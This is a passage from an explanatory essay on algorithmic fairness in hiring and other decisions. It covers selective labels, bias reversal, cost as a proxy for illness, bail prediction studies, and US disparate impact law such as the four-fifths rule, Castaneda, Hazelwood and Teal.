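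Now suppose a second panel, which does not know anyone's sex, finds 40 suitable people in each group. The men are the same 40 as before, and the women are the 20 the recruiters invited and 20 they wrongly rejected. Suppose too that the five extra women the model selected are all among the wrongly rejected 20. The model then selects 20 of the 40 suitable women (50%) and 30 of the 40 suitable men (75%), so it now fails equal opportunity, although its decisions have not changed.

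A 2018 review listed 20 measures of fairness, and Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of them as bias-preserving. Two of the 13 are bias-preserving only where a model can predict perfectly without using the protected trait. Wachter and colleagues want developers to decide whether the gaps in the labels are acceptable before relying on a bias-preserving measure. They argue that under EU law, using such a measure where earlier discrimination is established would help a claimant make an initial case, and the organisation would then have to justify the gap.

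Demographic parity does not show which decisions are right either. The firm could satisfy it by drawing 30 names from each group at random. Wachter and colleagues warn that imposing it blindly on loans could leave people with debts they cannot repay and so increase inequality. Demographic parity is mainly useful for revealing a gap that equal opportunity can hide, so that somebody has to explain it.

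### Mayson's claim about prediction

The law professor Sandra Mayson thinks that choosing a different measure would not fully solve the problem. In her article on criminal justice, *Bias In, Bias Out* (Yale Law Journal, 2019), she argues that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past unless someone intervenes. If police have arrested Black people more often than white people, an accurate prediction of arrests will be higher for Black people. A judge who relies on experience makes the same kind of forecast, but less precisely, and people are less likely to notice the disparity.

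Mayson therefore doubts the usual remedies of removing features that correlate with race, equalising the predictions, or going back to human judgment. She cites a study in which Richard Berk adjusted juvenile records so that a model would predict rearrest for violence at equal rates for Black and white juveniles. The model then missed 92% of such rearrests among white juveniles and 98% among Black juveniles. Most violent crime occurs between people of the same race, so she argues that more of the harm would fall on Black victims, to the extent that arrests reflect real crimes.

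She argues that officials should not try to predict serious crime unless some data fairly represent it. If such data exist, they should respond to high risk with support instead of detention where possible, without altering the prediction. The sales firm could likewise offer a product course to people returning from long breaks instead of rejecting them. But a firm with one vacancy and 50 good applicants can hire only one of them, whatever support it offers.

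Mayson's claim applies when the predicted event was more common in one group. If women and men have repaid their loans equally often, an accurate prediction of repayment creates no overall gap between them, even if loan officers used to favour men. Training a system on outcomes instead of past decisions can therefore remove some inequality, but not the inequality that affected the outcomes themselves.

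### Disagreement and power

Past decisions already contain somebody's answer to disputed questions of principle, so an employer who copies them because they are settled adopts that answer without saying so. An organisation can also rule out some patterns without complete agreement. Hellman and Eidelson disagree about principles and about Aliyah, but neither would defend deducting points for a foreign surname.

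A more serious worry is that analysts who chose the principles could gain the power to decide who gets hired without answering to anyone. Wachter and colleagues admit that the choice of what to hold constant when comparing groups is political, and that developers may choose whatever suits them. They recommend publishing these choices along with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can challenge the choices.

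Voting is another possible answer. Noothigattu and colleagues used responses to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should save, and combined them by giving each option points according to people's preferences. Kim and colleagues object that a majority can be wrong. Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, for example, voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A fair procedure can settle who has the right to decide without showing that the decision is correct. A university or a legislature can therefore still make the choice under an independent standard, provided that it gives reasons beyond what its staff have usually done.

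Principles also depend on judgments about cases more than their supporters sometimes admit. Kim and colleagues describe the anchored machine as always honest, but it may lie to a gunman who asks where your spouse is. They treat this as a well-known exception, which people accept because telling the truth in that case seems plainly wrong.

Kim and colleagues also propose a principle that they say requires no moral intuitions: act only for reasons that you could still act on if everyone with the same reasons did likewise. Someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone did so, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it. But the principle seems to allow an employer to reject women because its customers prefer dealing with men, since it could still do so if every employer with such customers did the same.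 Kim and colleagues' two other principles, respect for autonomy and maximising welfare, might rule this out, but anyone who looks for another principle at this point has already judged that the employer is wrong.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls made this two-way adjustment into a method he called reflective equilibrium. People begin with their considered judgments, the ones they make confidently and calmly when they have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would explain those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible on reflection, and continue until the two fit together. Eidelson recommends the method for his dispute with Hellman and stresses that it applies to general principles as much as to verdicts on particular cases.

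Few decision labels record considered judgments. A recruiter with thousands of applications decides quickly and may never have thought about whether career breaks matter. But some patterns are still justified when people examine them. If judges are right that young defendants are less culpable, for instance, a principle that sentences should follow the risk of reoffending should be revised. No comparable reason supports St George's deducting points from applicants because they were women, so that pattern should be rejected.

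On this middle position, past decisions are evidence that other evidence can overrule. Their weight depends partly on whether the decision-makers reached their views independently. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that career breaks reduce sales. A recruiter has an 80% chance of habitually marking candidates down for breaks if breaks do reduce sales, and a 40% chance of doing so out of custom or prejudice if they don't. One recruiter's habit then raises the odds that breaks matter from even to 2 to 1. Five recruiters who formed the habit independently raise them to 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If all five copied it from the same manager, the odds are only 2 to 1.

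The firm then finds sales records that would be ten times as likely if breaks made no difference as they would be if the recruiters were right. If the five recruiters judged independently, the odds fall to 3.2 to 1, still in favour of their view. If all five copied one manager, the odds fall to 1 to 5, and the firm should drop the penalty.

The calculation deals only with whether breaks affect sales. If they do, the firm still has to decide whether to hold a break against someone who left work because of discrimination, which takes the kind of judgment Rawls described. His method has a weakness here, because people who share a prejudice can bring their principles and judgments into line without noticing the prejudice. The senior committee that reviewed Franglen's program saw nothing wrong with it, but a committee that included some of the applicants the program had rejected might have disagreed.

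## Does the record show who was chosen or who did well?

The four positions differ first on what an organisation's records can prove. If experienced staff know best, a record of whom they chose is good enough to train on. If past decisions cannot set the standard, the organisation needs a record of who did well. An employer using business necessity as a defence also needs a record of who did well, because it cannot use its recruiters' choices to justify those same choices. People who would forbid only intentional discrimination would let the firm choose which label to train on, unless it chose the label to hurt a group.

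Recruiters' past decisions still affect the data when a firm switches from decision labels to outcome labels. The firm finds out how well people sell only by hiring them, so it has outcomes on file only for the people its recruiters chose.

### Missing outcomes

This problem, called selective labels, arises wherever a decision determines who gets the chance to succeed or fail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts want software that predicts who would miss a court date or commit another crime if released, but nobody can observe this for the defendants whom judges kept in jail. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples, including medical testing, child welfare, student placement and credit.

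The gaps in the record would matter little if decision-makers chose at random, because the people they chose would resemble everyone else. If decision-makers relied only on facts in the file, an analyst could estimate how a rejected applicant would have done from the results of accepted applicants with similar files. This method fails when the decision-maker noticed something the file omits, because two people with identical files may then differ in a way that affects both the decision and the result.

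Missing outcomes can cause problems even when the file is complete. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard statistical corrections often fail even then. One reason is that these corrections give extra weight to the few people with known outcomes who resemble those whose outcomes are missing. A firm that has never hired anyone without a degree has no such people to represent applicants without degrees.

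### Rambachan and Roth's model

The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth worked out how selective labels interact with prejudice in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, which is a different work from Mayson's article of nearly the same name. Their main example is a police officer deciding which pedestrians to search for contraband. The officer sees some facts that end up in the record, such as the pedestrian's age and the time and place of the stop, and others that do not, such as how the person was behaving. From all of this the officer correctly estimates the chance, p, that the person is carrying contraband, and carries out a search if:

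p ≥ c − τ × (1 for an African American pedestrian)

The term c is the burden of a search relative to the value of finding contraband, and τ measures bias. If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, the officer searches white pedestrians when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30% and African American pedestrians when it is at least 20%. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The officer estimates the risk correctly but applies a different threshold to each group. An analyst later receives the recorded facts and each person's race, but learns whether someone had contraband only if the officer searched them.

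Suppose the analyst trains a model on the results of the searches. Rambachan and Roth prove that as τ rises, the model's predicted risk for African Americans with any given recorded features falls or stays the same, while its predictions for white people do not change. For people with the same race and recorded features, the model's prediction is:

prediction = (average risk of all such people) + (average extra risk that only the officer could see, among those searched)

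The officer's bias doesn't affect the first term. The second term is usually above zero, because officers search people who look suspicious in ways the record omits, so the model overstates the risk for the population as a whole. A more biased officer also searches African Americans who look less suspicious, which lowers the second term. If an officer searched every African American, the term would fall to zero and the predictions for that group would be correct, while those for white people would still be too high. Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal.

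Their second theorem covers a model that predicts the officer's decision for everyone in the data. Each person's score is the share of people with the same race and recorded features whom the officer searches. As the officer's threshold for searching African Americans falls, their scores rise or stay the same, so the model inherits the bias. A third theorem gives the same result when the analyst takes the common shortcut of treating everyone without an outcome as a negative case. Here that means assuming that people who weren't searched carried no contraband.

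A hiring manager who is biased against a group sets a higher bar for its members, so fewer of them are hired and have their performance recorded. Those who are hired are unusually strong, so the more biased the manager is, the more highly a model trained on their performance will rate the group. This does not establish that the model is fair, because the theorem only compares more biased decision-makers with less biased ones. The group may still receive lower scores overall for other reasons.

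### A hiring example

Suppose applicants come from two groups, A and B. In each group, a third of the applicants have a 0.2 chance of succeeding in the job, a third have a 0.5 chance and a third have a 0.8 chance. Their files look the same, but the manager can tell them apart at interview. The manager hires applicants from group A if their chance is above 0.4, but hires those from group B only if it is above 0.6. The table shows how models trained in three different ways would score each group.

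| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True average chance of success | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chances of those the manager hires | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trained on outcomes of those hired | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Trained on the hiring decision | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Trained on outcomes, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The groups are equally good, but no model gives them equal scores. The decision-trained model scores group A far higher because the manager hired two-thirds of it and only one-third of group B. The outcome-trained model makes the opposite error and scores group B higher. A firm that relied on it might hire only from group B, expecting 80% of its recruits to succeed, and find that only 50% did.

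If the manager had used the 0.4 bar for both groups, the outcome-trained model would have scored both at 0.65, which is still too high but no longer unfair to either group. If the manager had instead favoured group B by hiring everyone in it, the model would have scored group B at 0.50 and group A at 0.65. Outcome labels can therefore disadvantage a group that an earlier decision-maker tried to help.

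Leaving group membership out of the data does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose groups A and B are the 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for the sales job earlier. Suppose also that 100 of the men and 400 of the women had taken a career break, and that breaks have no effect on success. The manager would hire 200 of the 500 applicants with a break and 800 of the 1,500 without, so a model trained on those decisions would score applicants with a break at 0.40 and those without at 0.53. Among the recruits, 75% of those with a break and 69% of those without would succeed, so a model trained on their outcomes would favor career breaks even though they make no difference. Rambachan and Roth show that when the recorded features reveal group membership only imperfectly, bias can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

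The same problem affects the evidence for business necessity. A firm that has marked applicants down for career breaks will have hired only those returners who made up for the break in some other way, so their sales records overstate how well returners in general would sell. If even these hires sell less than their colleagues, the evidence that breaks matter is stronger than it looks, but equal sales would be only weak evidence that breaks don't matter.

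Bias reversal also depends on the manager judging both groups accurately. Suppose the manager cannot tell strong applicants in group B from weak ones and hires a third of them at random. Those recruits succeed half the time, so the outcome-trained model scores group B at 0.50 and group A at 0.65. Group B now scores lower whether a model is trained on hiring decisions or on outcomes. Rambachan and Roth show that their results hold with some random error in the decision-maker's judgment, but they acknowledge that stereotypes, or larger errors about one group, could lead to different conclusions. They also assume that nobody's bias affects how the outcome is measured.

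### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people in which officers made a search, so they knew the result in every case. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", as the information an analyst would not have.

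The researchers used half of these records to estimate each person's risk from all the facts, including the officer's reason. In the other half, they simulated search decisions by hiding the results for people whose estimated risk fell below a threshold. They set a different threshold for each race and repeated this with increasing bias. Each time they kept half of the searches, but the African American share of those ranged from 80% to 95%. They then trained models on the remaining data, without the officer's reason, and counted how many African Americans each model placed in the riskier half.

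As the bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in that half. The model trained on the search decision placed more of them there, as did the one that treated every hidden result as negative. The simulation shows that the effects can appear in realistic data with an ordinary statistical model. It doesn't show how biased New York's officers were, because Rambachan and Roth created the bias themselves and based it on the model's assumptions.

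### Spending as a proxy for illness

An outcome label may also reflect decisions that other people made. The standard example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used in the 2010s to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider others in the upper part of the range.

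The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and its developers had excluded race from its inputs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Medical spending is therefore partly a record of who sought care and what doctors decided to provide.

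Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if the algorithm had ranked equally ill patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those it selected automatically, instead of 17.7%. They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
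|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models would have looked reasonable to someone who checked only how well they predicted. But predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Doctors who reviewed the original scores corrected little of the imbalance. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

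The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it tested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This required no special technique for fairness.

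Whether using cost as the label was a mistake depends on what the health systems wanted. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that if they wanted to save money, cost was an accurate label for their goal, and critics should object to the goal. Counting chronic conditions can also miss illness, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

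An analyst can sometimes recover missing outcomes if several people make the same kind of decision. Suppose a firm assigns applicants from group B at random to two managers. One hires only the top third, of whom 80% succeed. The other also hires the middle third, and 65% of that manager's recruits succeed, so the middle third must succeed 50% of the time. The firm therefore knows roughly how the first manager's middle third would have done, but it still knows nothing about the bottom third, whom both managers reject. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea into a general method and studies how much it can recover.

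Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied similar reasoning to 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to miss a court date. The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from the outcomes of defendants whom judges had released. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

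Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges seem to have ranked defendants differently from the model, rather than knowingly accepted the risk. If they had ranked defendants as the model did, stricter judges would have jailed the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the second most lenient fifth could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

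That comparison works because lenient judges had released the defendants, so their outcomes were on record. Estimating what would happen if a model made every decision is harder, because the model would release some people whom even lenient judges jailed. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files. In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimate that a model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without any more missed dates. They report that either improvement could also reduce racial disparities in jail.

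These estimates are too optimistic if judges could see dangers that the files omit. But the researchers got similar results even when they made fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see. They also found that a model trained on the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of what the judges added beyond the file was noise. The evidence against the judges' rankings is therefore strong, although the size of the benefit is less certain.

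### Testing recruiters against two models

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with 88,666 applications to the Fortune 500 firm they studied. Recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, and the firm hired about 10% of those. Partly because of Rambachan and Roth's results, the researchers did not train a model on the recruiters' interview decisions or assume that everyone the recruiters turned down would have failed.

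They built two models that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The first, a standard supervised model, chose the applicants with the best predicted chances. The second was an exploring model, which added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × (how unlike previous interviewees the applicant is)

The bonus favours people with unusual backgrounds, because interviewing them provides the most new information for the model. It shrinks as the model gets data on more people like them. If applicants from some background turn out to do badly, the model will stop selecting them.

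| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways. They first looked only at applicants the firm had interviewed, and found that those with high model scores were much more likely to be hired. The recruiters' apparent preferences had almost no relationship with who was hired. But this check would understate the skill of recruiters who were mainly good at weeding out hopeless applicants, because those applicants never reached an interview.

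The estimated hire rates in the table use interviewed applicants as stand-ins for similar people whom the recruiters rejected. This assumes that recruiters did not act on important information missing from the data. The assumption is more plausible here than in most hiring, since the recruiters never met applicants and saw little beyond the standard fields of an online form.

Finally, the researchers used the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. The applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so strict recruiters did not seem to be better judges of applicants. Among borderline applicants, those the exploring model rated highly did better at interview and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

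The standard model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half. This does not contradict the theorem about bias reversal, because this case probably does not meet the theorem's conditions. Recruiters had little private information, so the Black and Hispanic applicants they interviewed did not necessarily have hidden strengths. The label was also the firm's hiring decision, and Li and colleagues accept that the managers who made it may have been biased. If so, the model could have learned the managers' bias while avoiding the recruiters' bias.

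For the few recruits with performance ratings and promotion records, models trained to predict hiring seemed to predict later success better than one trained to copy recruiters. Li and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The performance ratings came from supervisors and may themselves be biased.

The exploring model's main advantage is that it would collect outcomes that earlier decisions left out. Li and colleagues could test this only partly, because they had only old records. If the model selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five. A firm using the model would interview all 50 and would have to accept some wasted interviews. A simpler option is to interview a small random sample of the applicants a model would reject.

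Without such new data or further assumptions, records may give only a range of possible answers. In the example with groups A and B, the firm knows nothing about the people it rejected. They might all have failed or all have succeeded, so group A's true average could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.77, and group B's from 0.27 to 0.93. Because these ranges overlap, the firm cannot say which group is better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly obtains only partial answers when decision-makers see information that the data omit. To get exact answers, it assumes that people with matching files are alike whether or not their outcomes were recorded, and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected.

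Checking a finished model is no easier. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data available for testing a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

### When only decision labels exist

Some tasks have no outcome that anyone could collect. When a teacher gives an essay 14 out of 20, no later event will show whether 14 was right. The same is often true when people label whether a message breaks a rule. A developer then has to train on people's decisions, but can still check them.

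Probably the most useful check is to have other teachers mark the same essays without seeing the pupils' names. Suppose essays by immigrant pupils average 11 when teachers can see the names and 12 when they cannot, while other pupils average 14 either way. Then one mark of the three-mark gap comes from knowing who wrote the essay. The other two could reflect the quality of the writing, or a prejudice against certain phrasing that hiding names does not remove. The developer could test for this prejudice by giving teachers two versions of an essay that make the same argument in different styles. Running both versions through the model would show whether it had learned the same preference.

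*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) proposes filling in some missing outcomes with decisions on which independent experts consistently agree. In the paper's simulations, combining outcomes and decisions this way worked better than the alternatives in every case except the method's known failure mode. The method would still not detect a prejudice that all the experts share.

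Later results can provide a partial check, though they measure something slightly different. A school could see whether pupils with high essay marks go on to do well in history, where they also have to build an argument. But if it used the essay marks to decide who could take advanced history, it would have no results in that course for the pupils it kept out.

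## How large a group difference calls for a defence?

An employer has to justify its model only once a challenger has shown that the model selects a protected group at a substantially lower rate. Selection rates almost never match exactly, partly because luck affects who applies in a given month. To decide which gaps matter, courts and agencies mostly ask how big the gap is and whether chance could explain it.

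### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a firm interviews 90 of 300 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the federal government is withdrawing. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact (the Guidelines call it "adverse impact"), but not a higher one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), smaller differences may still count if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms". People often mistake the rule for the law itself. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that it does not define discrimination, and that courts have generally refused to let it settle whether a challenger has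 made an initial case.

One weakness of the rule is that it ignores how many people applied. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to a firm that gives every applicant a 30% chance of being hired. By luck alone, one sex's hiring rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's about 45% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, in the journal Management Science, found that the rule can lead to large errors, both flagging employers who treat groups alike and clearing others who do not.

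The ratio also gives odd results when a firm selects nearly everyone or almost no one. A test that 98% of men and 80% of women pass has a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the rule, although women fail ten times as often. A model that selects 2% of men and 1.5% of women has a ratio of 0.75, which fails the rule, although raising the women's rate to 2% would change the decision for only one woman in 200.

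### Could it be luck?

The usual yardstick for chance comes from a case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. A random draw would have produced about 688. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court measured how much such draws normally vary by calculating the standard deviation:

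√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote that in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. Justice Powell, dissenting, accepted that the gap was not due to chance but denied that this proved intent. That objection has less force in a disparate impact case, where the challenger does not have to prove intent.

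To compare two groups of applicants, statisticians use a related formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the share of all applicants selected. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same chance of selection. In the example, the firm interviewed 132 of 500 people, so p is 0.264 and the denominator is 0.0402. Dividing the gap of 0.09 by 0.0402 gives a z of 2.24. Analysts commonly treat a z of 1.96 or more as statistically significant, because luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

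| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | How often luck would produce such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 300 | 42 of 200 | 0.70 | 2.24 | 2.5% |
| 45 of 150 | 21 of 100 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 11% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 | 0.5% |

The first firm has a problem on both measures. The second has the same selection rates but half as many applicants, so its gap could plausibly be due to chance, though 250 applicants are too few to clear the firm. The third firm easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance is a poor explanation for its gap. In a large enough sample, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. With a million applicants of each sex, rates of 50% and 49.8% would also give a z of 2.83.

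The sales model from earlier selected 375 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. Its impact ratio is exactly 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule, but z is 3.55 and 75 fewer women than men got an interview, so a court could well ask the firm for a defence. If the model counted only breaks of more than two years, it would select 390 men and 375 women, z would fall to 0.69, and the firm would probably not need a defence.

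If a model always gives the same answer for the same file, chance affects the gap only through which people happened to apply, and z helps to show whether the gap would persist with the next batch. The second firm can therefore run its model on old files to see whether the gap persists, instead of waiting for more applicants.

The z formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when numbers are small. Suppose a firm interviews 7 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The formula gives 2.25, which looks significant. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine people from 20, and 5,860 of them, or 3.5%, include two women or fewer. A gap at least this large in the women's favour is just as likely, so luck would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, which is not significant by the usual 5% standard. A common rule of thumb is to use an exact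 test when any group's expected number of selections or rejections is below five. Here, the expected number of women interviewed would be 4.5 if both groups were selected at the same rate.

### Gaps too small to matter

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that courts generally want a gap to be practically as well as statistically significant. No fixed number defines practical significance. One guide is the four-fifths rule, and another is the number of people who would have received a different decision. In the third case above, 200 more women would have been selected for interview at the men's rate, which is a large number of interviews even though it is a small share of 10,000.

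Not every court requires both statistical and practical significance. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a police drug test that used hair samples. About 1.3% of Black officers' tests and 0.3% of white officers' tests were positive for cocaine, so the impact ratio for passing was about 0.99. The court held that the officers could make their initial case on statistical significance alone.

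When a model scores millions of people, even small group differences are usually statistically significant, so whether a difference calls for a defence depends mostly on its practical significance. That is harder to define, and an employer can't be sure in advance how large a difference a particular judge will require.

### Choosing whom to compare

Three months after *Castaneda*, the Court showed that the outcome of a case can depend on which groups are compared. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) concerned a suburban district near St. Louis that hired its first Black teacher in 1969. The trial judge compared the district's teachers with its pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison and said the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the local labour market. For jobs that need no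 special training, such as driving a truck, the general population may be a suitable comparison.

Title VII had covered public employers only since March 1972, so the Court also looked separately at the teachers hired after that date. Over two school years, 15 of the district's 405 new teachers were Black. The expected number depended on whether the labour market included the city of St. Louis, where the schools tried to keep a teaching staff that was half Black. With the city included, 15.4% of available teachers were Black, the expected number was about 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. With only the surrounding county, the share was 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. Justice Stevens, dissenting, noted that a third of the district's new teachers had lived in the city when it hired them. The majority sent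 the case back for the trial judge to decide which market to use.

The Court added that figures on actual applicants would be "very relevant" if reliable ones existed. In an opinion printed with *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Justice White had reservations about how little weight applicant data had received. Employers that use a model can usually provide better applicant figures than Hazelwood could, since the software records everyone it scores.

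Applicants are sometimes the wrong group to compare. People who know they fail a published requirement may not apply, and then the firm's records don't show the gap. That is why the Court in *Dothard* accepted national figures on height and weight when women challenged minimum sizes for prison guards. It is also one reason why census figures on diplomas were useful in *Griggs*.

An employer may reasonably leave applicants who lack a legally required licence out of the comparison, but narrowing the comparison can also hide a real gap. Suppose the sales firm compares only men and women with the same work history. Its model selects 40% of applicants without a career break and 15% of those with one, whatever their sex, so the impact ratio in each category is 1.0. The firm has assumed that a career break is a good reason to reject someone, which is what it was supposed to prove.

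Regression analysis, which estimates the gap that remains after allowing for other factors, raises the same difficulty. Chien and her co-authors describe how New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card's credit algorithms disadvantaged women. The investigators used regression and found no unlawful discrimination, and the bank could explain each decision it was asked about by factors such as income, debt and credit score. How reassuring these findings are depends on whether those factors are justified.

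### Tracing the gap to the model

A challenger must also show that the practice caused the gap. Suppose a firm's advertisements reach mostly men, so that 800 men and 200 women apply, and its model selects 20% of each group. Men make up 80% of those selected, but the model's impact ratio is 1.0 because it selects both groups at the same rate. A challenge to the imbalance would be better directed at the advertising.

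The most direct evidence about a model comes from changing one thing in it and running it again on the same applicants. In the sales example, removing the weight on career breaks closes the whole gap. In a large model, other features may produce the same effect as the one an analyst removes, so the analyst may be able to show only what the model does as a whole.

Sometimes the gap comes from a score that another company supplies. In Massachusetts, rental applicants sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, partly because its scores relied on credit histories, which are worse on average for Black and Hispanic applicants. They also argued that the scores gave too little weight to housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord much of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders, so the court made no final ruling on how much of the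 gap SafeRent caused.

An employer can't answer this kind of evidence by showing that its final totals are balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68. From those who passed, officials promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white ones, or 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones. The state argued that this "bottom line" was enough to defeat the claim. According to *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990), most federal courts that had considered such a defence had accepted it.

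The Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects each employee's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not help the 22 who had failed a test that might have been unrelated to the job. The state would have to show that the test measured skills a supervisor needs.

The same reasoning applies to a screening model with a cut-off. If the model rejects women at a much higher rate than men, the firm must defend it even if recruiters later favour the women who remain. Favouring them would also expose the firm to disparate treatment claims from men. *Teal* is less clearly relevant to a score that recruiters weigh alongside other information, because candidates in that case had to pass the test to proceed.

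### A test on 4 million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied these measures to models that employers were using. Their data came from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses job applicants through online games, and covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company agreed not to control the findings, though it could ask the researchers to remove confidential information. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

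Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, speed of thought and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The label is close to a decision label because it records whom the employer chose and kept. The company also tries to remove group differences from each model before use. An applicant who scores at least 0.5 gets a recommendation, and on average 58.2% do. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications and staff could not have read them all.

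The researchers first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics had done in an earlier study that found no cause for concern. They then separately tested each position where at least 30 applicants from the group had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because hundreds of tests will produce some large gaps by chance, they also applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged.

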